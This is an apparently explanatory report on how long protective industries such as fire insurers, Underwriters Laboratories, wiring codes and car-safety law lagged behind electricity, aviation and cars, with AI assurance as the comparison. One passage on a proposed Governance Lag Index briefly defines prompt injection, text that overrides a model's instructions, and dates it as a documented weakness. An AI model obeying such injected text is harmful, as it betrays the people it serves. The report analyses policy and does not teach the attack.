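# How long protective industries lagged behind electricity, cars, medicines and networked computing, and how AI assurance compares

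## What is a protective industry, and how can its delay be measured?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are standard examples. They brought hazards such as fires, electric shocks and stolen data, and testing laboratories, certifiers, inspectors, auditors, insurers, security firms and regulators grew up around them to limit the harm. This report calls these organisations a protective industry. Many people believe that such an industry always arrives decades after the technology. The belief matters now because companies and governments are deciding how quickly to build one for artificial intelligence (AI). Checking whether it is true requires some care with dates.

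### Which technologies belong in the comparison

The three-part definition comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), the technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make new products and processes easier to invent. They add that most technologies have each property to some degree, so there is no sharp line between general-purpose technologies and the rest. Based on their price data, electricity, motor vehicles and computers might all qualify, though to very different degrees. Relative to consumer prices, electricity and cars became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in its last four decades.

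Medicines fit the definition badly, because a new heart drug does little for a steelworks or a bank. The comparison still includes them because drug approval is the best-known system in which a product must pass tests before anyone may sell it, and people who propose safety tests for AI often point to it.

### What the checkers do, and who would pay them

Testers put a product through trials and report the results. Certifiers are outside bodies that formally state that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Auditors are qualified outsiders who systematically examine whether a company's claims are true and whether it meets the standards that apply to it. Insurers price the risk of loss and can refuse cover to anyone who has skipped a check. Regulators write legally binding rules and can fine a firm or take its product off the market. Assurance is the evidence that testers, certifiers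 and auditors produce for people who cannot check for themselves.

Early American aviation needed independent checks on pilots. Insurers relied on a statement that each pilot filled in. According to *Safety Takes Flight*, by the American testing company UL (originally Underwriters' Laboratories), many pilots inflated their flying hours and left out their accidents. Insurers therefore could not tell careful pilots from reckless ones or set premiums to match their risk.

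The economist George Akerlof illustrated the general problem with second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), "lemons" being American slang for bad cars. In his example, the cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average quality falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

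A market for safe products can unravel in the same way. In an invented example, a safe electric heater costs £10 to make and is worth £14 to a buyer who knows it is safe, while a dangerous one costs £3 and is worth £4. If half the heaters on sale are dangerous and buyers cannot tell them apart, they will pay no more than £9, the average of the two values. That is less than the £10 a safe heater costs to make, so its maker leaves the market and only dangerous heaters remain. Now suppose a laboratory will test a heater for £1 and put a mark on those that pass. The safe maker's costs rise to £11, but the marked heater can sell for up to £14, so both the maker and the laboratory can stay in business. This works only as long as dangerous heaters fail the test, because if their makers could buy the mark too, buyers would go back to paying £9.

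Akerlof also lists guarantees, brand names, chains and the licensing of trades such as medicine as remedies. Guarantees and brands work best when buyers soon find out how good a product is, because they can then claim on the guarantee or switch brands. They work less well against dangers that are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a cause. Akerlof also warned that such private institutions tend to be few and large, and can gain harmful power.

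The model covers only harm to the buyer, but a faulty heater may burn down the house next door and a car may kill a pedestrian. These bystanders have no part in the sale, so even a perfectly informed buyer may spend too little on protecting them. Economists have partly explained weak computer security this way. Unless a law, a court or an insurer represents bystanders' interests, demand for checking can stay low long after the danger is well known.

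### Four milestones and a starting line

A protective industry does not arrive on a single day. Four milestones break its arrival into parts that historians can date separately:

- the first specialist body, an organisation whose main work is checking the technology for safety or security;
- the common standard, a written set of requirements or tests that many firms use;
- the binding requirement, a law, or a contract term that firms cannot avoid, that makes them meet the standard or submit to a check;
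- maturity, when there are qualified independent checkers, common standards, routine use and measured evidence that harm is falling.

They need not come in that order. Maturity is the hardest to assign a date to because its last condition requires figures showing that people are safer, and a trade can have thousands of certified practitioners without such figures.

The lag is the number of years from a technology's mass deployment to a milestone, and it is negative if the milestone came first. Mass deployment means the year the technology reached about a quarter of households in the country under discussion, or the nearest dated substitute where no household figure fits. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, but by that point the technology is no longer a curiosity and most of the people it will affect have yet to encounter it.

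The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau instead date the arrival of a general-purpose technology from the point where it reaches one percent use in the median industry. That gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology, although Thomas Edison's company had opened a large power station in New York by 1882 and mainframe computers had predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. One percent suits a study of productivity, but it is too early for a study of public danger because most people don't yet have anything to fear. A household count ignores factories, but this seems to matter little for electricity, because nearly 70 percent of American homes had a connection in 1929, only slightly more than the share of horsepower that ran on electricity in the median manufacturing industry.

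### One technology, many lags: commercial aviation

*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, later posted to the forum LessWrong, covers how slowly governments respond to new inventions. A reader there suggested adding aviation and estimated a lag of 17 to 23 years between the Wright brothers' first flights in 1903 and the first national regulation. The reader dated that regulation to 1920 in Britain, 1921 in the Soviet Union and 1926 in the United States, when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act.

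In 1903, though, nobody sold flights, so a regulator would have had almost nobody to protect. The first scheduled passenger airline opened on 1 January 1914, across Tampa Bay in Florida. *Small World, Big Future*, from the airline trade association IATA, describes two flying boats, one with room for a single passenger and the other for two, and dates the last flight to 5 May of the same year. Provenzo (1979), in *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line*, gives the end date as 31 March, when daily service stopped. The Air Commerce Act came a little over twelve years after the airline opened. Scheduled airmail is a better starting point, because the Tampa Bay airline lasted only one tourist season. The US Post Office began flying mail between New York and Washington on 15 May 1918, regular flights ran along a transcontinental route by 1924, and the early airlines grew out of the mail contracts. The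 Act came almost exactly eight years after the first of these mail flights.

The end date, like the start date, depends on which event is chosen. President Coolidge signed the Act on 20 May 1926, but according to the FAA, today's American aviation regulator, the first regulations under it came out on 31 December and the first pilot's licence the following April. Individual states had acted much earlier. On 8 June 1911, Connecticut's governor signed a law to register aircraft and license their operators. *Airborne Pioneers*, a history of flying in the state, calls it the world's first aviation law, but UK Parliament records show that Britain's Aerial Navigation Act received royal assent six days earlier.

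Private checking also preceded federal checking. From July 1921, only three years after the first airmail, members of the National Aircraft Underwriters Association agreed to insure only aircraft that UL had registered, and in August UL published a rulebook for civil flying. A contract term that firms cannot avoid would count as a binding requirement, but owners could avoid this one by flying uninsured. UL's aviation department was a first specialist body with its own standard, but it bound hardly anyone. It registered 47 pilots between 1921 and 1925, in a country that had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots in 1921, and certified 11 aircraft as airworthy.

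| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | US Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22.4 |
| First scheduled passenger airline, January 1914 | US Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 12.4 |
| First scheduled US airmail, May 1918 | US Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 8.0 |
| First scheduled US airmail, May 1918 | Insurers require UL registration, July 1921 | 3.1 |
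| First powered flight, December 1903 | Connecticut law, June 1911 | 7.5 |
| First scheduled passenger airline, January 1914 | Connecticut law, June 1911 | −2.6 |
| Civil flying resumes in Britain, April 1919 | British Air Navigation Regulations, April 1919 | 0 |

The 1920 date for Britain in the LessWrong comment is a year late. The government formally restored civil flying after the First World War by issuing the Air Navigation Regulations on 30 April 1919, according to RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919*. The regulations, printed in The London Gazette (1919), already covered registration of aircraft, licensing of personnel and certificates of airworthiness for passenger planes, so the British lag for peacetime commercial flying was zero.

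For the United States, eight years seems the fairest figure for a binding national rule. Much of that delay was political. President Wilson proposed in 1919 that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but *FAA History* notes that Congress took no action. Congress acted in 1926 at the urging of aviation leaders, who believed that the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal rules. If the lag is measured from the point when a quarter of households travelled by air, it is negative, because far fewer did in 1926. Depending on the starting point, the same law can be 22 years late or decades early. Explaining why some industries get their rules early would take more cases than this one.

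### Earlier attempts to measure the delay

The 2013 notes define regulatory lag as the time between a technology becoming feasible and a regulation that reacts to it. They estimate the lag at more than five years for high-frequency trading (computers that buy and sell shares in fractions of a second), more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for computer hacking. The dates come from news reports and law articles because, according to the notes, hardly any research had compiled such delays.

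The date a technology becomes feasible is an unreliable starting point for measuring delay. According to the notes, high-frequency trading became possible in 1998, stayed marginal until 2005, and became controversial with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. On 10 June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, published rules that made exchanges pause trading in certain shares after sudden price moves. The lag to those rules is twelve years from 1998, five years from 2005, or five weeks from the crash. The notes leave these rules out because they did little about the underlying problem, which is a defensible judgement call. The notes' figure for hacking looks too high given their own dates. The first telephone "phreaks", who tricked the network into giving free calls, appeared in the mid-1960s, about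 twenty years before the American computer-crime law of the mid-1980s and about twenty-five before the first big police operation, in 1990.

A more formal attempt appeared in March 2026. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposes a Governance Lag Index (GLI) built on four dates: when someone first documents a failure, when a non-binding framework addresses it, when a legislature enacts a law, and when an authority can enforce it. The index adds the intervals between them:

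GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The two middle dates cancel, so the total delay is T_enforce − T_doc, the time from documentation to enforcement. The middle dates show how that time was divided among the stages.

AI looks exceptionally slow in Wedd's comparison. Aviation took about 4.5 months, from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the plane's worldwide grounding. Nuclear power took about four months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Pharmaceuticals took about seven years after the first clinical doubts about the painkiller Vioxx, and finance took 82 months after the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. For AI, the delay is counted from September 2022, when prompt injection, a trick in which text fed to a model overrides its instructions, was first documented. By March 2026 the delay had passed 40 months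 and had not ended.

The cases measure delay between different kinds of events. Three of the four older cases start at a disaster, while the AI case starts at a published weakness. The nuclear row does not follow the index's formula, because the official report listed as documentation dates from October 1979, three months after the shutdown listed as enactment, which would make the index negative. The end points also differ. Grounding one aircraft takes an emergency order from a regulator that already has the power to give it. For AI, Wedd requires an enforced statute that specifically makes developers fix one named weakness before deployment, a test that few older industries would have passed quickly. The paper describes the index as a proposal that needs further validation.

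Failure-First, the research project that published Wedd's paper, has also applied the index to 90 AI failures and weaknesses documented between 2013 and early 2026. Only nine had reached enforcement, with a median lag of 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years. The shortest lag was 65 days, for a recall after one of Waymo's driverless cars had a near miss with a school bus, and the longest was 3,008 days, for racial bias in an algorithm that predicts reoffending. The other 81 cases are still open, so the typical lag for the whole set is unknown and may well be longer. The project compares its median with "typical regulatory response" times of 12 to 36 months for a new aircraft type and 36 to 84 months for a new class of drug. But its explanation of the aircraft figure shows that this is the time from application to approval, when a long wait protects the public from an unapproved product, whereas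 a long governance lag leaves people exposed.

The choice of cases biases the comparison, and measuring each lag more accurately would not fix this. Because disasters prompt laws and the date of a law marks the end of a lag, a table of completed lags over-represents disasters. It tends to miss dangers that engineers removed before anyone was hurt and harms that lawmakers never addressed, since neither leaves much trace in legislation. Comparisons written to advise on AI policy also rely on a few famous examples. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (a 2024 working paper) uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet, while RAND, the American research organisation, uses nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

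Electricity, cars, medicines and networked computing are also a biased sample, because all four became indispensable. A history of them leaves out any technology that faded because buyers never came to trust it. Measuring the delay from widespread use removes the bias towards disasters from the start date, but four cases are still too few to support an average.

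## Why did electrical safety testing begin before most homes had electricity?

Fire insurers acted early on electrical safety because they paid when buildings burned. Insurers in New York published wiring rules in 1881, and a laboratory in Chicago began testing electrical products in 1894. By 1916, only about a quarter of American homes had electricity. Insurers did not pay in the same way when somebody died of an electric shock, and protection against shock took much longer to arrive.

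### When electricity reached a quarter of homes

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened on 4 September 1882 with 59 customers. By 1884 it had more than 500, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The best guide to electricity's spread over the next two decades is the number of electricians, which the Bureau estimated for 1880 and 1890 and counted from 1900.

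| Year | Share of US homes with electricity | Electricians |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | almost none | about 1,200 |
| 1890 | below 8% | about 15,000 |
| 1900 | below 8% | 50,717 |
| 1907 | 8% | no count |
| 1910 | between 8% and 16% | 120,241 |
| 1912 | 16% | no count |
| 1920 | 35% | 212,964 |
| 1929 | 68% | no count |

The household figures for 1907, 1912 and 1920 come from *The System Builders*, a set of history lecture slides, and the 1929 figure comes from Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide. If the share of homes with electricity had risen steadily from 16 percent in 1912 to 34.7 percent in 1920, it would have passed 25 percent in 1916. The true date may be a year or so later, because growth seems to have sped up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* shows that homes used 910 million kilowatt-hours in 1912, 1,731 million in 1917 and 3,190 million in 1920.

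Other evidence fits this timing. *Technology as Freedom* (Tobey, 1997), a history of electricity in American homes, reports 26.6 electric irons per hundred homes overall in April 1922, but 60 per hundred homes with electricity. That implies about 44 percent of homes had electricity. The same calculation for 1929 gives 74 percent, somewhat above the study guide's 68. Farms were far behind towns, with only 9 percent connected in 1929.

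### Insurers and engineers write the first rules

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's fire insurers, adopted a standard for electric lighting on 19 October 1881, eleven months before the Pearl Street power station opened. Edison was already lighting individual businesses, such as a Manhattan lithography firm. *NEC – History and Purpose* (Lynett, 1950) reprints all seven of the standard's rules. Wires had to have 50 percent more capacity than their lamps needed, and two coats of insulation. Arc lamps, which make light by passing a current between two carbon rods, needed glass globes to catch falling sparks. Any supply from outside had to have a shut-off where it entered the building.

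An owner who wanted electric light also had to apply to the board's Committee on Police and Origin of Fires for permission. The application gave the number and kind of lamps, and came with a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate of how much current the wire could carry. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented insurers across the country, adopted the same rules in 1882.

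Insurers were already seeing losses from electrical fires. Earley (2021), who was secretary of the American wiring code committee for 30 years, writes in *125 and Counting* that one group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. This is only one group's count, and mills full of cotton dust burn more easily than houses, but a rate that high would probably have worried insurers.

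Britain acted almost as early. Godalming in Surrey had a public electricity supply in 1881, as Installer's *The story so far* notes, and in February 1882 the Phoenix Fire Office, an insurer, published wiring rules by its engineer Musgrave Heaphy. On 11 May the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee to write wiring rules, whose members included the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Some later accounts say Parliament asked for these rules, but the Society's *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*, dated 21 June 1882, state that its own Council appointed the committee.

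The Society's 21 rules called for fuses, pieces of soft metal that melt and break the circuit if the current grows too large, and described them as "of the very essence of safety". No part of a wire was to get hotter than 150°F (about 66°C). Wires within reach of rats and mice needed a hard casing.

However, British insurers did not accept the engineers' authority. By 1899 at least 26 sets of wiring rules were in use, according to *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, published by the Society's modern successor, the IET. A contractor wiring one house might have to satisfy both the electricity supplier's rules and those of the owner's insurer. By 1916 more than 50 insurers had adopted the engineers' rules as their standard. Britain had a written standard in 1882 but took 34 years to reach something close to a common one.

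### The New York deaths of 1889

Accidents in New York frightened the public, and the government then acted, but the wiring rules began differently.

Edison sent his current through underground cables. Companies that lit the streets with arc lamps used much higher voltages and hung their wires from poles, which cost far less than digging trenches and insulating cables, according to a CUNY history of New York's lighting. In October 1889 a Western Union lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. Mayor Hugh Grant then ordered the high-voltage arc lights off and told the companies to remove, repair and upgrade their overhead lines, according to History News Network.

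Much of the surviving evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Harold Brown was an engineer who campaigned against alternating current, the system Edison's main rivals sold. His *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* that October lists the dead, and six of the entries appear to be New York deaths within five weeks. A journalist who saw the lineman die wrote to Edison the same day that the death would make "what you have to say on this matter most opportune" (*Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke*). American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago* quotes a warning from one of Edison's assistants that a man ringing a doorbell might be struck dead.

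The mayor's order was a direct response to the deaths, but it dealt with high-voltage wires outdoors. Insurers had written their rules for wiring inside buildings eight years earlier, to prevent fires.

### From a world's fair to a national code

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to fund a system for testing electrical products before sale, but they refused. The main source for how he got his laboratory is Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised company history that reprints parts of the historian Scott Knowles's *The Disaster Experts*. The account is favourable but includes some awkward details.

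In 1892 the insurers of the coming Chicago world's fair considered refusing cover. The fair's organisers were running miles of untried wiring beside walls of jute and plaster. In response, the director of works strengthened the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. The insurers also brought Merrill from Boston to examine the wiring, and they agreed to insure the fair partly because of his inspections.

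Accounts differ on how well this worked. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records no major electrical fire, but Earley writes that the jute front of the electrical display often caught fire. Both could be true if the fires were small.

After the fair, fire insurers and some equipment manufacturers backed Merrill's new Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. According to Brady's *129 Years*, it began with $350 of equipment in a room above a fire insurance patrol station. Merrill signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, for asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. He found that the paper was fireproof but that it was absorbent and did not insulate. In 1895 the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. It became a corporation, Underwriters Laboratories, in 1901, according to the company profile *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

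Merrill's tests covered products, but installers had no single set of rules for connecting them because by 1896 the United States had five incompatible electrical codes. Manufacturers could not easily design for a national market, and nobody could write a single training manual. On 18 and 19 March 1896, 23 people met in New York to combine the codes. The group included Merrill, insurers, architects, fire engineers, and representatives of General Electric, Westinghouse and telegraph companies. They drew on the five American codes and on German and English rules, then sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers in the United States and Europe.

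The minutes, which Earley quotes, show that the group worried about strict rules as well as weak ones. One remark was that if costly standards stopped people from installing electricity, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums". The insurers wanted fewer fires but also wanted electrified buildings to insure, so they had a reason to settle on rules that builders could afford. The National Electrical Code came out in 1897.

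| Event | Year | Years from Pearl Street (1882) | Years from mass deployment (1916) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York insurers' wiring rules | 1881 | −1 | −35 |
| First specialist body: Merrill's bureau | 1894 | 12 | −22 |
| Common standard: National Electrical Code | 1897 | 15 | −19 |
| Underwriters Laboratories incorporated | 1901 | 19 | −15 |

Measured from household use, the lags for the specialist body and the common standard are both negative, meaning that both came first. Measured from when mills, theatres and offices installed electric light, the lags would be closer to zero or positive, since those buildings came before homes and worried insurers most. With Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date of 1894, the specialist body has no lag and the common standard has a lag of three years. None of these starting points gives a delay of several decades.

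### How insurers turned losses into inspections

Four steps linked an insurer's losses to the wiring in a particular building.

The first was shared funding. If a single insurer had paid for a test, its competitors could have used the result for free. Associations of insurers avoided this problem by splitting the cost, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters began contributing to Merrill's work soon after it started. Merrill later said the insurers had contributed a quarter of a million dollars in total.

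Next, the insurers published a list of approved fittings in the 1899 supplement to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, so that electricians would know in advance what the underwriters would accept. The supplement advised electricians not to use anything else. A manufacturer whose switch was missing from the list had a strong reason to submit it or improve it. Merrill recalled that after an early report criticised several fire sprinklers, their makers visited the laboratory and began making the suggested changes.

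Inspectors then checked the building itself. The 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* gave a large role to the "Inspection Department having jurisdiction". It required power station operators to test the insulation of their circuits at least once a day, unless instruments monitored it continuously, and to keep the results for inspectors. Inspectors could allow exceptions in writing, for instance where a generator was too heavy to stand on an insulated base. This let them deal with cases the committee had not foreseen, but left much to one inspector's judgement.

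Finally, insurers decided whether to cover the building and what to charge. An owner could ignore the code by going uninsured, as early pilots could fly uninsured. But this was probably less attractive for building owners, because a building was worth more than most early aircraft and its lender also stood to lose if it burned.

Cities and other public authorities then wrote the code into law. Lynett, an official of the National Board, noted in 1950 that governments all over the country had adopted it, although it had no legal force of its own. Every state has since adopted it, but it takes effect only when a state or local authority adopts it, according to *National Electrical Code* by ESFI, an American electrical safety charity. The code therefore has no single date on which it became binding, and for many buildings an insurance contract required it before local law did.

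In 1906 Underwriters Laboratories began labeling individual products, with inspections at the factory. Use of the labels grew from fifty million a year in 1915 to fifty million a month in 1923. In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the insurers' and began charging manufacturers for tests. This "auditee pays" arrangement, in which the company being checked pays its checker, created a risk that the laboratory would go easy on its customers.

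Merrill had several defences against this. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half failed. Staff did not work as consultants on failed products. Inspectors visited factories, and the laboratory retested products at least once a year. Councils of outside experts, many from insurance companies, had to approve the laboratory's findings. Insurers still used the results to judge their own risks, so they had a reason to notice if the tests became too easy. The evidence that these defences worked comes largely from the laboratory's own history.

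### Why protection against shock came later

The New York insurers' seven rules of 1881 had no section on danger to people, but the British engineers' rules of 1882 did. The engineers wanted to ensure that nobody inside a building could receive a shock from alternating current above 60 volts, and they limited the voltage difference within a room to 200 volts. Both groups were dealing with the same technology, but the engineers were responsible for more than fire damage to property.

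The American code did protect some workers. The 1897 edition suggested insulated platforms around high-voltage machines whose frames could not be insulated, so that anyone touching the machine would have to stand on the platform. In August 1914 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal measurement laboratory, issued fuller rules for people who worked on or near live equipment. By 1916 the Underwriters Laboratories newsletter was printing reports of labourers, fishermen and linemen killed by power lines.

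Fuses do little to protect people from electric shock. A fuse on an ordinary American household circuit might allow 15 amperes to flow, because the wire can carry that much without overheating. Roughly a tenth of an ampere through the chest can stop the heart, so a current far too small to blow the fuse can kill someone.

A ground-fault circuit interrupter compares the current that flows out along one wire with the current that returns along the other. If less returns, the missing current may be passing through a person into the ground. The device cuts the power when the difference reaches about four to six thousandths of an ampere, according to OCWR's *Protect You From Electrical Shock Hazards*, guidance from the office that oversees workplace rights in Congress.

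In 1941 Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, began testing how much current healthy volunteers could stand. Each held a bare copper wire in one hand and rested the other on a brass plate while current passed through the body. A committee on the use of electricity in farming paid for the work, according to *History of the GFCI*. The tests laid the groundwork for the ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI), which Dalziel invented in 1961.

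The national code first required ground-fault circuit interrupters in 1968, for underwater lights in swimming pools, according to Sords Electric's *GFCI's and Grounding ~ NFPA* (2012). ESFI's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)* dates the requirement for outdoor sockets to 1971, but a list on Daily Kos dates it to 1973 and gives 1971 for sockets near pools. Both date the bathroom requirement to 1975. The 1968 requirement came 71 years after the first national code and 52 years after electricity reached a quarter of homes.

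Federal law came later still, after Congress created the workplace safety agency OSHA in 1970. In the early 1970s OSHA applied the code to workplaces and required laboratory approval for much of their electrical equipment. In 1988 it set up a programme to recognise the laboratories whose tests it would accept.

It is debatable how much of the delay came from the insurers' priorities. No cheap interrupter existed before the 1960s, and the code committee acted quickly, requiring one within seven years of its invention. But earthing, which gives stray current a safe path into the ground, needed no such invention, and DIYWiki's *Wiring regs history* dates the first requirement for it in the British rules to 1934. Dalziel's tests could also have been done decades earlier if someone had paid for them. The technology explains the wait after 1961 better than it explains why so few people looked for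 a solution earlier.

Fire tests also would not have revealed the danger of asbestos. Underwriters Laboratories and other fire prevention experts helped make it popular in houses and schools because it does not burn. Its fibres later proved deadly to people who breathed them in during mining, manufacture or removal. According to the laboratory's history, asbestos also saved many lives by stopping fires, which may be right.

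Electrocutions in the United States averaged an estimated 1,101 a year between 1971 and 1980, including 491 from consumer products, according to ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*. ESFI's *Download the GFCI Code Book* gives an average of 246 a year for 2011 to 2020. The population grew by about half between the two periods, so the risk per person fell by roughly 85 percent.

ESFI links the fall in deaths to interrupters, but household devices cannot account for all of it. Annual deaths fell by 855, and preventing all 491 consumer-product deaths would explain only 57 percent of that drop. Safer tools and working practices probably explain some of the rest. The code applies mainly to new buildings and renovations, so its benefits spread slowly. Measured evidence that harm from shock was falling, one of the conditions of maturity, therefore dates from the 1980s at the earliest, more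 than 60 years after mass deployment.

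## Why did the United States have no national car safety standards until the 1960s?

Congress first authorised national safety standards for cars in 1966, about 46 years after car ownership reached a quarter of American households. Until then, governments tried to reduce road deaths by licensing drivers, installing traffic lights and enforcing speed limits, but almost nobody outside the car industry checked whether a car protected its occupants in a crash. Carmakers and most officials blamed the deaths on bad driving, courts rarely held makers responsible for dangerous designs, and buyers could not compare the safety of different cars.

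### From luxury to household item

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and began mass-producing it in 1913. According to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025), most American car owners in 1909 were rich people who drove for leisure or status, but by 1919 many middle-class families owned a car for practical use. Makers had little need to compete on safety at first. The historian James Flink writes in *Car Culture* that demand far exceeded supply in the early 1900s, even though buyers paid cash on delivery and got no warranty.

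The table below shows registered cars per household, using registrations from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) and household counts from Brower, Ruggles and Sutch's *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence*.

| Year | Cars registered | Cars per 100 households |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 194,400 | 1 |
| 1913 | 1,190,393 | 6 |
| 1918 | 5,554,952 | 24 |
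| 1919 | 6,679,133 | 28 |
| 1920 | 8,131,522 | 33 |
| 1930 | 23,034,753 | 77 |

These ratios overstate household ownership, because businesses owned some of the cars and some families had two. Simanaitis Says (2013), a motoring blog, puts the share of households with a car at about 25 percent in 1920 and more than 50 percent in 1930. Mass deployment therefore began within a year or two of 1920.

Other countries were far behind the United States in car ownership. Eli and colleagues calculate that British ownership per person was 36 percent of the American level in 1913 and only 14 percent in 1929. About 14 percent of British households had a car in 1951 and 31 percent in 1961, so the share probably passed a quarter in the late 1950s.

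### Early rules for drivers and streets

American states began regulating drivers while cars were still rare. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri required driving licences from 1903. Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference on street safety, which led to a model traffic code in 1926. From 1927 Massachusetts required car owners to carry liability insurance, so that the people they injured could collect compensation.

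States adopted these rules unevenly. South Dakota did not license drivers until 1954, and New York became the second state to make insurance compulsory only in the 1950s. Still, the first licences came 17 years before mass deployment, and the model code only six years after it.

Britain had regulated the vehicles themselves even earlier. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help with frightened horses. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, which scared horses and damaged roads, so a walking attendant made some sense. In 1878 Parliament cut the distance to 20 yards and dropped the general requirement for a flag.

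The law suited light petrol cars poorly when they appeared in the 1880s. A car limited to walking pace was of little use, and the attendant did nothing to make its brakes or steering safer. Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons in 1896. By the household measure, the 1865 Act came more than 90 years early, but it addressed the dangers of a different kind of vehicle.

Britain fell further behind the United States in motoring after 1913. Eli and colleagues point to price, because tariffs and costly local production made a Model T roughly 20 to 150 percent more expensive outside the United States. Enthusiasts blamed the Act for Britain's slow start, but it cannot explain the later decline because Parliament had lifted the restriction in 1896.

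### The public argument over who was to blame

The historian Peter Norton's article *Four Paradigms* (2015) argues that Americans of the 1920s did not simply tolerate road deaths, and that thinking they did mistakenly judges one era by another's standards. Streetsblog SF's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) reports similar research by a scholar named Vardi, who found a "moral panic" about traffic deaths in the early years of the car.

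In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. The law would have regulated vehicle design only three years after mass deployment. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the law, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

The industry then put more effort into shaping how people thought about streets. Norton (2008) argues in *Fighting Traffic* that ideas about what streets were for had to change before cities could rebuild them for cars. People had walked and played in the road, and early safety campaigns expected drivers to look out for them. Carmakers and their allies promoted the idea that pedestrians should keep out of the way, and popularised the word "jaywalker" for those who did not.

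UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises Norton's work, calls the 1920s to the 1960s a period of "Control". Its methods were engineering (better roads), education (teaching people to drive and walk carefully) and enforcement (policing them). This approach did not address what happened to people inside a car when it crashed.

### Why nobody outside the industry checked the design

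Driver error was a plausible explanation for crashes because most involve someone's mistake. The "Control" approach also seemed to work. American road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, with no federal rules on car design. But people drove so much more that annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to more than 36,000.

The mistake was to treat the cause of a crash as the only cause of the injury. A driver might skid through carelessness and then die because the steering column drove into his chest. A safer column might have let him survive the crash, but officials who recorded only why the car skidded would never learn that the column had killed him.

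States did regulate some equipment, such as lamps and brakes, and the historian Lee Vinsel argues in *Moving Violations* (2019) that regulation shaped the American car from the beginning. But the state rules mostly helped drivers avoid crashes, and engineers in the industry wrote most of the technical standards.

The law could have made carmakers pay for unsafe designs. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, write that carmakers at first told injured people to sue the driver, and told drivers who blamed the car to sue whoever had sold it. They date the first suits against carmakers to 1917, but the most famous such suit ended in 1916.

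Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and it had no contract with MacPherson because it had sold the car to a dealer. Under the older rule, a buyer could generally sue only the firm that sold him the product, with exceptions for things such as mislabelled poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court ruled that a maker owes a duty of care to foreseeable users of any product that will put lives in danger if carelessly made. Buick was liable because a reasonable inspection would have found the bad wood.

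The *MacPherson* ruling, which other states gradually followed, gave carmakers a reason to inspect wheels. It did much less for crash protection, because a rigid steering column was part of a car's intended design, not a manufacturing fault. As late as 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court ruled that the intended purpose of a car did not include collisions, even though its maker could foresee them. In 1968, 52 years after *MacPherson* and two years after Congress had acted, another appeals court disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors*, holding that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes.

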